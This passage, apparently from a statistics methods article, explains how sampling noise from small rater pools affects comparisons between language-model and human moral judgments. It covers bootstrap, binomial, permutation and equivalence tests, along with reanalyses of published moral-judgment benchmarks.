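| 50/50 | 50% | 50–69% | 50–62% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 61–75% | 66–71% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 88–90% | 90–90% |

*Expected accuracy in predicting one rater's vote, with ties broken at random (arithmetic).*

Accuracy has no simple correction, so a study should report both bounds for it. Squared error can be corrected. Predicting a hidden vote from the share of the other raters who said "acceptable" gives an average squared error K/(K − 1) times the oracle's, which is 25% too high with five raters and 11% too high with ten. Including the hidden vote in the share makes the error 20% or 10% too low. Multiplying the first error by (K − 1)/K or the second by K/(K − 1) gives the same estimate of p(1 − p), the floor for predicting a single vote. Dividing that estimate by K gives the floor for predicting the vote split.

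Researchers also bound the ceiling by splitting the sample in half. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* uses the correlation between the two halves as the lower bound and the correlation between one half and the full sample as the upper bound. With ten raters under Beta(2, 2), the bounds would be 0.56 and 0.88. The true ceiling of 0.85 is much closer to the upper bound, so the midpoint would be a poor estimate.

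### Bootstrapping the raters

The bootstrap treats the observed votes as the population. For each item, the researcher draws K votes from the K observed votes, with replacement, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the vote split, and any score based on it, might change with different raters.

Resampled vote splits vary too little, because a small sample of raters understates disagreement. Their average variance is 20% too low with five raters and 10% too low with ten. With K raters, multiplying the variance by K/(K − 1) corrects this, as does drawing K − 1 votes each time instead of K.

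Neither correction helps with a 5–0 vote. Resampling five identical votes always gives 5–0, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is zero. But a divided population can easily produce a 5–0 vote, as the 70/30 act showed. The corrected average is right over many items because the bootstrap overestimates the noise in close votes by enough to compensate, although it is wrong for the unanimous items on their own.

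A bootstrap can also simulate a model with no real error. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used one to test whether irrelevant text changes a model's answers. The average absolute change in accuracy is above zero even if the text has no effect, because the answers vary anyway. They drew all the simulated groups of answers from those given without the extra text, measured the average absolute change in accuracy between groups, and subtracted it from the observed change. A similar bootstrap for moral judgments would draw both the model's answers and the raters' votes from the observed human votes.

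Zhang and colleagues caution that subtracting the floor does not give an unbiased estimate of the real effect. For example, a model that always answers "100% acceptable" on the 70/30 act is wrong by 30 points, and with five raters its average absolute difference is also 30 points. Subtracting the floor of 17 would leave 13. The floor is a useful benchmark for a model with no real error, but subtracting it from an absolute difference can hide most of a large error.

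### Bootstrapping items and raters together

Researchers usually want to generalize to other moral cases as well as other people. If every item has its own raters, resampling whole items with their votes attached is enough. The differences between items already include the raters' chance errors, so resampling the votes within each item as well counts those errors again. This makes the variance of the average vote share 36% too high with five raters per item and 26% too high with ten.

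Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, nevertheless prefer to redraw both when comparing two models. In their simulations, this gave smaller p-values than resampling items alone. Smaller p-values were correct there because one simulated model was better by design, but these comparisons can't show how often the method would find a difference between two equally good models.

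Things change when the same people judge every item, because raters and items then both have to be resampled separately. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* shows that doing this naively counts the leftover noise three times. Suppose the variance of a score comes from three sources, with 2 units from the choice of raters, 3 from the choice of items and 1 from noise. The true total is 6, but the naive bootstrap gives 8. Resampling only raters gives 3 and resampling only items gives 4, because each includes the noise once. The paper's correction is

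$$\sigma^2 = 2\,(\sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{items}}) - \sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

which gives 2 × (3 + 4) − 8 = 6.

When one person judges many items, the bootstrap must resample that person's votes together, because some people are stricter than others and a strict rater lowers the "acceptable" share on every item they judge. Suppose the same five people judge 100 items on which opinion is evenly divided, and their personal rates of saying "acceptable" have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of the overall "acceptable" share is then about 5 points. A bootstrap that redraws each item's votes separately would give about 2, and it would understate the true value even more with more items.

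Resampling the five people, each with all their votes, gives about 4.5 points. This is still too low, because the (K − 1)/K bias now depends on the number of people in the study. With split halves, each person should likewise stay in one half for all items. Homan and colleagues list the assumption that responses are independent across items as a limitation of their method. Golan and colleagues avoided the problem in their significance tests by treating each group of ten people, with its own sentences, as one observation.

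### One set of votes, four methods

Suppose five different people judge each of ten items, and the numbers of "acceptable" votes are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The aim is to estimate the squared-error floor for predicting these vote shares.

| Method | Before correction | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Split into groups of two and three | 0.167 | 0.040 |
| Leave one rater out | 0.250 | 0.040 |
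| Bootstrap over raters | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Posterior under Beta(2, 2) | n/a | 0.040 |

*Four estimates from the same 50 votes (arithmetic).*

For squared error, the resampling methods must agree after correction, because they all reduce to averaging k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)) over items and dividing by K. The Bayesian estimate also agrees, because these votes happen to fit a Beta(2, 2) prior almost perfectly. It would be 0.032 with Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 0.047 with Beta(10, 10). Resampling doesn't require choosing a prior, but its estimate is still uncertain with so few items. A bootstrap over the ten items gives the floor a standard error of about 0.007, roughly as large as the effect of switching priors.

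Looking at the items separately shows a bigger difference.

| Votes | Items | Floor from resampling | Floor from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 4–1 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 3–2 | 4 | 0.060 | 0.044 |

*The same floor by type of vote, with majorities for either verdict combined (arithmetic).*

The posterior gives much more believable estimates for single items, but for an average over several hundred items, resampling is simpler and doesn't depend on a prior.

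For cross-entropy, resampling does badly even on average. In each 4–1 item, hiding the dissenter leaves four identical votes, which give the hidden vote a probability of zero and make the score infinite. Treating the observed vote shares as the population gives a floor of 0.469 nats. The usual entropy correction raises this to 0.549, and BEST with the Beta(2, 2) prior gives 0.584.

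## Testing whether a model's gap exceeds sampling error

A noise floor is an average over all the groups of raters a study could have drawn, but the study drew only one. Even the oracle's error will therefore exceed its floor in some studies. To conclude that a model is wrong, a researcher has to show that its gap is larger than sampling error would plausibly produce.

### One item

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a person will find an act acceptable, but only three of five raters do. If the model is right, the binomial probability of three or fewer "acceptable" votes is 0.08. This is above the conventional 5% threshold, so the vote does not contradict the model. The probability of two or fewer is 0.009, so a vote with only two "acceptable" ratings would contradict it.

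This is the exact binomial test. Because a model can be wrong in either direction, researchers usually double the smaller tail probability. That gives 0.16 and 0.017 here, so neither conclusion changes. The next table shows the doubled probability for every possible prediction.

| Raters who said "acceptable" | 5 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48–100% | 69–100% | 96–100% |
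| 80% | 28–99% | 44–97% | 71–87% |
| 60% | 15–95% | 26–88% | 50–70% |

*Model predictions that the vote cannot reject at the 5% level (arithmetic).*

With only five votes, the test has little power. A model that gives 50% can never be rejected, because even a unanimous vote has a doubled probability of 0.0625. A model that gives 90% for the 70/30 act is wrong by 20 points, but the test detects this in only 16% of samples. If the model gives 70% and the truth is 90%, the test rejects the model only on a 0–5 vote, which happens once in 100,000 samples.

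Predictions of exactly 0% or 100% are the exception, since one dissenter is enough to reject them. But the dissenter may have misread the question, so such a rejection is weak evidence about moral opinion.

If the model's probability comes from repeated answers, the test must allow for chance in both the human and the model answers. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, use a permutation test. They pool the human and model answers to a question, reassign them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and measure how different the groups are. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. With five raters and five model answers, this test rejects a match only if the two shares differ by at least 80 points.

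Hong and colleagues had far more data, from US opinion surveys. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer 498 contentious questions as a member of various demographic groups. For every group, the test rejected a match on at least 75% of the questions, and rejections were more common where people were more divided. The share of rejected questions rises with the number of respondents, so it doesn't measure how wrong the model is. With a large enough survey, the test would reject a model that was off by two points.

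#### Testing hundreds of items

In a study that runs one test per item on 1,000 items at the 5% level, even a perfect model would be rejected on up to 50 items on average. Hong and colleagues describe no correction for multiple testing, but their rejection rate of 75% is much too high to be due to chance. The correction matters a great deal in a study with only a few rejections.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 items the threshold becomes 0.00005, and even a unanimous vote among five raters cannot reject a prediction between 12% and 88%. A less strict remedy controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which tests a model against each human annotator in turn, recommends this approach.

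Neither remedy adds information to five votes. To find out whether the model matches people in general, it is better to combine the items into one test.

### Subtracting the noise from squared error

Squared error splits into the model's real error, (p − q)², and sampling noise, p(1 − p)/K. The votes themselves provide an estimate of the noise, which the researcher can subtract:

$$D = (v-q)^2 - \frac{v(1-v)}{K-1}$$

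To see that D is right on average, start with the mean of v². This is the square of the mean plus the variance:

$$E[v^2] = p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

Since v(1 − v) is v − v², its mean is

$$E[v(1-v)] = p - p^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{K} = p(1-p)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

Dividing by K − 1 gives the subtracted term an expected value of p(1 − p)/K, which is the amount sampling noise adds to the expected squared error. Subtracting the term therefore gives E[D] = (p − q)².

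The proof assumes that raters are independent, as the binomial formula does, but raters needn't have fixed opinions. Li and colleagues show that the vote share has the same mean and variance whether each rater always gives the same verdict or wavers between two.

Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, derived this correction for medical images on which experts disagree. Their version sums the same expression over all possible diagnoses, so it also works for moral questions with more than two verdicts. They call the uncorrected average "severely biased". In one experiment they simulated a perfect predictor, drew each item's true share uniformly from 0% to 100%, and gave each item two or five labels. The correct answer was zero, and the corrected estimate was much closer to it than the uncorrected average was. The uncorrected average for one verdict would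 settle at 0.083 with two labels per item and 0.033 with five, however many items were added.

If the study estimates the model's probability from M answers, those answers add noise of their own, and the same argument removes it:

$$D = (v-\hat q)^2 - \frac{v(1-v)}{K-1} - \frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{M-1}$$

Both K and M must be at least two.

#### Why single items can come out negative

The next table shows D for a model that gives 70% for the 70/30 act, which is exactly right.

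| Votes for "acceptable" | Probability | Squared error | Noise estimate | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 30.9% | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 13.2% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

*The corrected distance for a perfect model with five raters (arithmetic).*

The six values, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly zero. That requires some of them to be negative, and here two thirds of samples give a negative result. An unbiased estimate of a squared distance near zero has to fall both above and below zero, even though the squared distance itself can't be negative.

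Researchers should average D over all items, keeping the negative values, and interpret only the average. Replacing negative values with zero would bring the bias back, because nothing would cancel the overestimates. In this example, the average would then be 0.026, and a perfect model would appear to be off by 16 points (the square root of 0.026).

For a perfect model, the standard deviation of D on one item is p(1 − p)√(2/(K(K − 1))). For the 70/30 act and five raters this is 0.066, which is much larger than the errors we want to detect. But the average of D over 500 such items has a standard error of only 0.003, so a perfect model's average would exceed 0.005 in only about 5% of studies. The average for a model that was wrong by 9 percentage points on every item would exceed 0.005 in about 80% of studies. Five votes per item are enough to detect moderate errors if there are several hundred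 items.

This standard error assumes different raters for each item. If the same people judge many items, D is still right on average, but its standard error has to be estimated by resampling people as well as items. Raters who copy each other are a worse problem, because copying makes the noise estimate too low, which biases D itself.

### Simulating votes from the oracle

The other way to test a whole dataset works with any score. We assume the model matches the population perfectly, so that its probabilities are the population splits, and simulate the votes raters would give.

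1. For each item, draw K simulated votes using the model's probabilities.
2. Score the model against the simulated votes exactly as the study scored it against the real ones.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of simulated scores that are at least as bad as the real score.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a procedure of this kind called consistency resampling, which comes from work on weather forecasts. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) also describes it.

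These works test calibration, which is a weaker requirement than matching each item's split. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, people choose a verdict 60% of the time across all the items where the model gives that verdict 60%. Suppose half the acts in a dataset have 90% approval and the other half 30%, and a model gives 60% for all of them. The model is calibrated but wrong by 30 points on every act. With one vote per act, its expected squared error would be 0.24, the same as if every act had 60% approval. With two or more votes per act, the average of D would be 0.09, the square of the 30-point error.

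When the score is raw squared error, the simulation can miss a model's mistake. Suppose a model predicts 70% acceptance for acts that 80% of people accept. With five raters, its expected squared error is 0.01 from the mistake plus 0.032 from sampling, or 0.042 in total. The simulated votes come from a 70/30 population, which is more divided than the real one, so sampling alone produces an expected error of 0.042. Because the two errors are equal, the test has almost no chance of detecting the mistake, however many items there are.

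Cross-entropy is worse, because the same model would score 0.526 nats against the real votes and 0.611 against the simulated ones, making a wrong model look better than a perfect one. Using the corrected distance D as the score in the simulation solves this. D averages 0.01 for this model against the real votes and zero against the simulated votes.

A researcher who wants to report absolute difference can instead simulate the oracle from a fitted Dirichlet prior by drawing a population split for each item, drawing votes from that split, and scoring the split against the votes. On the 80/20 acts, the oracle would be off by 0.131 on average and the model that gives 70% by 0.179. The result depends on the prior, with all the weaknesses described earlier.

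*Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) cites experiments with ten classes in which consistency resampling gave p-values that were too small, so it rejected calibrated models too often. Before relying on any simulated test, it is sensible to run it on data simulated from a perfect model and check that it rejects that model about 5% of the time.

#### Comparing two models

Testing whether one model is closer to people than another needs a different simulation. Pandita and colleagues simulate the case where the models are equally good by tossing a coin to choose which model's distribution each answer comes from. They check how often the difference between the two mixed sets is at least as large as the difference between the actual models.

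Comparing two models by squared error requires no noise correction when their exact probabilities are known. Both are scored against the same votes, so the sampling term is the same for each and cancels in the difference between their scores. The term doesn't cancel with absolute difference, which can favour a slightly overconfident model.

### What share of the gap does sampling explain?

Readers often want one figure for how much of a reported gap is sampling error. The natural definition is the oracle's expected mismatch divided by the observed mismatch. For squared error, we can calculate it directly from the votes:

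$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{average of } v(1-v)/(K-1)}{\text{average of } (v-q)^2}$$

For absolute difference, the numerator is the floor computed from the binomial sum. The two measures give quite different results for the same model and votes.

| Model's prediction for the 70/30 act | Absolute difference | Share explained | Squared error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.173 | 100% | 0.042 | 100% |
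| 60% | 0.179 | 97% | 0.052 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.246 | 70% | 0.082 | 51% |
| 0% | 0.700 | 25% | 0.532 | 8% |

*Expected mismatch with five raters and the share that the oracle would also show (arithmetic).*

The difference arises because real error and sampling noise add up in squared error but not in absolute error. In squared error, the model that gives 50% has a real error of 0.04 and sampling noise of 0.042, for a total of 0.082. In absolute terms, its real error is 0.20 and the floor is 0.173, but the observed gap is only 0.246. Sampling error sometimes pushes the vote share towards the model's prediction and sometimes away from it, so much of it cancels out.

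The cancellation is complete for the model that gives 0%, as it was for the model that always answered 100% in the discussion of bootstrapping. If we divided the floor by the gap, we would still attribute a quarter of the gap to sampling.

The ratio for absolute difference therefore overstates how much sampling contributes to the gap, so the squared-error ratio is the one to report. The square root of the average D gives the remaining error in the original units. If the average D is negative, sampling can account for the whole gap.

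### Sorting items by how the raters voted

Studies of moral judgment often report clear and controversial cases separately, as Russo and colleagues did with their Moral Dilemma Dataset. Sorting cases by the same votes later used to score the model can create a gap where none exists.

Suppose every item in a dataset has a true split of 80/20, and five people vote on each. A perfect model predicts 80% for every item.

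| Vote, in either direction | Share of items | Perfect model's average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 4–1 | 42% | 0.01 |
| 3–2 | 26% | 0.24 |

*Items that all have a true split of 80/20 (arithmetic).*

All the items are equally hard, and the model is right about every one. But about a quarter of them look closely divided, and the model appears to be off by 24 points on those. It looks overconfident there, because an average of only 56% of raters on these items said "acceptable", and underconfident on the unanimous items. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model exaggerates consensus on hard moral questions.

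This happens because the researcher has selected items on which the sample happened to be unusually divided. With ten raters, only 12% of the items would have a vote of 6–4 or closer, but the perfect model would still appear to be off by 23 points on them.

Subtracting the noise doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof that D is unbiased relies on averaging over every vote an item could have received. On the unanimous items in this example, the average D is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of 20 points.

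#### Sorting with different raters

One remedy is to use some raters to sort the items and the others to score the model. With five raters, two can sort the items. They will disagree on 32% of the 80/20 items, but the other three will still call those items "acceptable" 80% of the time on average, so the perfect model no longer looks biased. Repeating this for all ten pairs of sorters and averaging the results uses every vote.

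In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 language models label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They classed each text as clear if two of the students agreed on its label and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared the models' labels with the third student's. In the seven studies where the students agreed more overall, the models matched the third student on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. The third student's labels weren't used to sort the texts, so the lower agreement on ambiguous texts is not a product of selection.

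The two students who did the sorting can't serve as a human benchmark on the ambiguous texts. There were only two possible labels, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the third student. Their average agreement with the third student is 50% by construction, so the models' 66% doesn't show that the models are better than people.

Researchers could also use disagreement between models to identify the harder moral cases, leaving all the human votes for scoring. Nakamura and colleagues found that the 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided the students. Among the more reliable studies, two randomly picked models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when the students were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. Online workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. Groups sorted this way would be imperfect, but chance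 variation in the raters' votes would not bias them.

#### Sorting with the posterior

The other remedy is to replace the raw vote share with the posterior mean from a fitted Dirichlet prior, both for sorting the items and for comparing them with the model. If the true split on every item is 80/20, the fitted prior will cluster tightly around 80%, so a 3–2 vote hardly moves the estimate and all the items correctly end up in one group.

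In a more varied dataset that fits a Beta(2, 2) prior, the items with a 3–2 vote for "acceptable" have a posterior mean of 56%. The oracle's predictions for those items would average 56%, not the 60% in the votes, so the model's average should be compared with 56%. This tests only the average, because the oracle's predictions for individual items would vary around 56% with a standard deviation of 16 points. A model's prediction for one item that is about that far from 56% is therefore not a sign of error.

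### Showing that a model does match

If a test fails to reject a model, either the model is good or the study is too small to detect its errors. Suppose a model is off by 10 points on each of fifty acts on which people split 70/30, with five raters per act. A test based on the average D would miss this in roughly two out of three studies. *Classifier Calibration* likewise treats a failure to reject as only a lack of evidence against the model.

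Unlike a standard test of difference, an equivalence test takes a mismatch as its null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable error, and can claim a match only by rejecting the hypothesis that the model's error is at least that large.

With the corrected distance, there are three steps.

1. Choose the margin δ before seeing the results, for example 10 points. In squared error this is δ² = 0.01.
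2. Calculate the average of D over all items and add 1.645 standard errors. This is the upper end of the range of plausible real errors at the 5% level.
3. If the result is below δ², conclude that the model's root mean squared error is smaller than δ.

With 500 of the 70/30 acts and five raters each, the upper limit on a perfect model's squared gap would typically be about 0.005, which corresponds to a gap of 7 points. That would support a claim that the model is within 10 points of the population, but not within 5. To have an 80% chance of showing that a perfect model is within 10 points, a study would need about 270 such acts. It would need about 4,400 to have the same chance for 5 points.

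Five votes on a single item are never enough to show that a model's prediction is within 10 points of the population share. Even after a 5–0 vote, that share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 100%. For an act that splits people 70/30, a study would need nearly 60 raters on that item to show a match this close, even if their vote share exactly equaled the model's prediction.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the same logic to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the rest. The null hypothesis is that the person agrees with the rest better than the model does, by at least a set margin. If the test rejects this hypothesis for at least half of the annotators, it supports replacing them with the model.

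In a test like this, a small study makes the model less likely to pass. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied the test to 288 annotators who had each rated only ten pairs of texts, and found the individual tests "severely underpowered". This made the proportion of annotators that the model beat uninformative, so the paper instead reported a simple average of how often the model did as well as the person left out. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to studies in which each annotator labels only a few items, which is common with online workers.

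A model whose average error is within the margin can still be badly wrong on some items. A model that is perfect on 96% of items and wrong by 50 points on the other 4% has a root mean squared error of 10 points. If those few items all concern one topic, such as abortion or euthanasia, the model could pass overall while badly misrepresenting opinion on that topic. Researchers who care about particular topics should choose them in advance and run a separate equivalence test on each, which takes several hundred items per topic when each item has only five raters.

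## What the correction does to published comparisons of models and human moral judgment

Russo and colleagues reported a large gap between language models and human moral opinion, and they collected enough votes to check it. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 stories from the same Reddit forum as *SCRUPLES*, with 51,776 human verdicts, or 32 per story, on whether the writer behaved acceptably. For each story, they asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then took the absolute difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share.

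The average gap was 0.25 for OpenAI's GPT models, 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models and 0.22 for a "council" in which different models took turns answering. Russo and colleagues also sorted the stories into five bands by consensus, the share of commenters who sided with the majority. In the most divided band, where consensus was 60% or less, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the council.

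### Average gaps with dozens of raters

| | Reported gap | Perfect model, 32 votes and 32 answers | Perfect model, 5 votes and 5 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models, all stories | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Council, all stories | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| GPT models, most divided stories | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Council, most divided stories | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

*Reported gaps from Russo and colleagues. The other columns are arithmetic, with population splits spread evenly from 0% to 100% for all stories and 50/50 for the most divided ones.*

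Most of the gap between the GPT models and human judgment remains after the correction. In this design, sampling can add at most about 0.10 to the average absolute difference, and it can't make the average smaller than the real error. The GPT models' real error on the most divided stories is therefore between about 0.24 and 0.34.

Russo and colleagues don't publish squared errors, but we can still put an upper limit on the share that sampling noise explains. The average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, which is 0.25² = 0.0625 for the GPT models. Sampling noise from 32 votes and 32 answers contributes at most 0.013, so it explains at most 21% of the squared error for the GPT models and, by the same calculation, 27% for the council. On the most divided stories, the noise is at most 0.016, which limits its share to 14% for the GPT models and 17% for the council.

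If Russo and colleagues had collected only five votes and five answers per story, noise could have accounted for the whole reported gap of 0.25, and the 0.34 gap on divided stories would have been only 0.09 above the gap expected from a perfect model.

The averages are weak evidence of how good the models are, however. A model that always gave the majority's verdict with complete confidence would have a gap on each story equal to the share of people who dissent. The five bands contain almost equal numbers of stories, so this share averages about 0.25, the same as the GPT models' score. A model that always answered 50% would also average 0.25. The consensus bands separate these two models, because on the most divided stories the confident one would miss by 0.45 and the other by only 0.05. The GPT models' 0.34 is what a model would score if it gave the same verdict about 84% of the time on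 stories that split people evenly.

Russo and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. GPT-4o mini's gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34. That is larger than the gap from always naming the majority verdict, so the model must have sided with the minority on something like a fifth of the stories. Sampling more people or model answers would not remove that kind of error.

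#### Uneven vote counts and grouping by consensus

The number of votes per story could vary widely around the average of 32. Russo and colleagues chose the 1,618 posts from a larger collection, for which they report an average of 42 replies with a standard deviation of 5.7, although their totals (684,360 replies to 22,451 posts) imply an average of about 30. A standard deviation of 5.7 would raise the floor by about 1%. Even if half the stories had 12 votes and the other half 52, the floor for an evenly split story would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12.

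Sorting stories by the same votes that later score the model is a more serious problem in principle, as the example of the 80/20 items showed, but with 32 votes the effect is small. A story on which the population splits 70/30 lands in the most divided band 13% of the time with 32 votes, whereas five voters would split three to two on it 44% of the time. A perfect model would still show a gap of about 0.05 in the band with the most consensus and 0.10 in the band with the least. Some of the rise in the models' error on divisive stories would therefore occur even if the models were perfect, but this effect is far too small to explain a rise to 0.34.

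#### What else could cause the remaining gap

Part of the remaining gap may come from changes to the text rather than from the models' ignorance of human opinion. The commenters judged the original posts, but the models read versions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten to remove traces of the forum. When Russo and colleagues checked the rewriting with 100 people, readers of the new versions gave the usual answer to factual questions about the story 86% to 92% of the time, so some details that mattered to the verdict may have been lost. An oracle for the original posts would also lose points for such changes.

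The rewriting did fix a different problem, a bias towards the person telling the story. On the original posts, the models matched commenters fairly well when over 90% supported the writer (a KL divergence of 0.12) but badly when over 90% opposed the writer (above 0.35). Sampling error would affect both groups about equally, so it doesn't explain this difference. After the rewriting, the two divergences were 0.12 and 0.14.

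The two versions of the paper also differ on which verdict is more common. In the 2025 preprint, Russo and colleagues say that 63% of the verdicts favoured the writer and 27% went against them, while the version published in 2026 reverses these figures. The preprint's order fits the forum's usual pattern. The absolute difference is the same whichever verdict one counts, so a slip in the text would not affect the gaps.

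#### A gap that is too small

Russo and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving the model a different set of moral values for each answer, sampled from the values people mention when they discuss similar topics. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, about what a perfect model would show. On the most divided stories it fell from 31 points to 5.

That last figure is too good, because 32 independent answers would have missed the observed vote share by 7 points on average even if the model's probability had equalled it on each of those stories. Perhaps the researchers pooled answers from several runs, or compared averages over many stories instead of single stories. They also chose one setting of the method by comparing five values on the same dilemmas, which makes the result look better. Their 95% interval for the 8-point gap, plus or minus 0.2, comes from rerunning the model ten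 times, so it covers chance variation in the model's answers but not in who commented.

A test on 300 new stories is more convincing, because the gap fell from 24 points to 11, a little above the floor of about 8 expected with 32 votes per story. The method seems to remove most of the excess error, although a gap close to the floor doesn't rule out some remaining excess.

#### Human noise in a study of moral scenarios

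Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a human benchmark in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They recruited 727 Americans to rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). They then split the ratings into random halves 1,000 times and compared each scenario's two averages. The halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and this difference was significant on a standard test every time, even though it was due only to chance. They conclude that a significant absolute difference between a model and people is not in itself evidence of a meaningful mismatch.

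Noise also explains at most 4% of any model's mean squared error on this benchmark. This assumes that the differences between halves are roughly normally distributed, which makes their average square 0.083 and the floor for the full set of ratings a quarter of that, 0.021. The errors were 0.57 for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, 1.00 for GPT-5, 1.37 for GPT-4o mini and 1.92 for GPT-3.5.

The spread of the ratings implies that close to 90 people rated each scenario. With five raters per scenario, noise would have added about 0.36 to every error score. Qwen's error would have been about 0.91, and 40% of that would have come from the small sample.

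Dillion and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which models did much worse after the researchers reworded 30 scenarios. Some of the new versions made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People found them more confusing and varied more in their ratings. The models' error was 1.08 points higher on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. After controlling for confusion and the spread of human ratings, the difference fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant.

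Sampling error did not necessarily cause the rest. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.66 for the reworded scenarios and 1.30 for the originals. Even with only five raters per scenario, that difference would increase the expected sampling error by 0.13 points. Most of the change after the adjustment must come from something else that goes with varied ratings, such as unclear wording or real controversy, and Dillion and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate these. The interval around 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the models may still have been considerably worse on the reworded scenarios.

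Their most important result for the Moral Dilemma Dataset is that asking a model the same question 500 times was among the worst ways to get a distribution of answers to the moral scenarios. They compared this with asking the model directly what share of people would choose each answer, or how spread out the answers would be. Repeated questions were also the worst method for both models tested on 36 questions about family values, taken from a survey with at least 1,000 respondents in each of 32 countries. With that many people, sampling error is about one percentage point, so the mismatch there came from the models or the method. Russo and colleagues relied on repeated questions, so some of the gap they found may come from a model repeating its own most likely answer, even if it could have estimated how people divide.

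### Ceilings that the votes leave uncertain

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) scores models by how often they give the same label as the majority of human raters. It uses 500 items from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral test cases, each judged by three people from a pool of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, while two raters agreed with each other on 88.1%.

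We can't tell from these figures how close the models came to the ceiling. The agreement between people implies that about 18% of the items had a two-one vote. If about 6% of the wider population dissents on every item, the majority of three will nearly always match the popular verdict, and the oracle would score 98.8%. If all the disagreement is on a quarter of the items, where the population splits 50/50, the majority on those items is random and the oracle would score only 88.1%. A symmetric Beta prior that fits the agreement rate gives 94%.

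Three votes per item are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, because they are enough to estimate the average amount of disagreement but not how it is distributed. The best models could be ten points below the ceiling or already at it. A fourth person would match the majority between 88% and 93% of the time, so the models did about as well as another person or slightly worse.

Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to pick the moral principles behind their judgments, and the raw overlap looks poor.

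| Choice of reasons | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday wrongdoing (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles in judging excuses (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Reason in justice cases (agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 |

*From Machidon and colleagues. Overlap is the number of principles that both chose, divided by the number that either chose.*

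They describe the second row as the strongest divergence because it has the lowest overlap between people and models, 0.235. But people also overlap least with each other in that row, and the difference between the two columns is smaller there than in any other row. Both columns compare one set of answers with another, so the human figure is a fair reference without any correction for the number of raters. The models do choose different reasons from people, but they diverge more in the other three rows.

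People and the leading models differ most clearly in why they reject excuses. People most often called an excuse irrelevant (37.9% of answers), while the models most often called it morally wrong (57.0%). The human figure averages about 300 answers, so chance in individual answers would move it by only about 3 points. But all those answers come from five people with a broadly Central European background, and differences between raters add more uncertainty. If raters differ by 15 points in how often they use a label, an average over five of them is uncertain by about 7. The models called excuses morally wrong at least 19 points more often than people did, which is probably too large a gap for that uncertainty to explain, though this applies only to people like these five.

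#### Verdicts near a cut-off

Sorting shares into categories lowers the ceiling even when each case has more raters. In Sauter and Schirmer (2026), *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 132 people judged 20 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. Each dilemma had up to four versions, and each person saw only one. If raters were divided evenly among four versions, each version had about 33. The researchers sorted both the human share and the model's probability in favour of breaking the rule into three classes (below 40%, 40% to 60%, and above 60%) and counted how often the classes matched.

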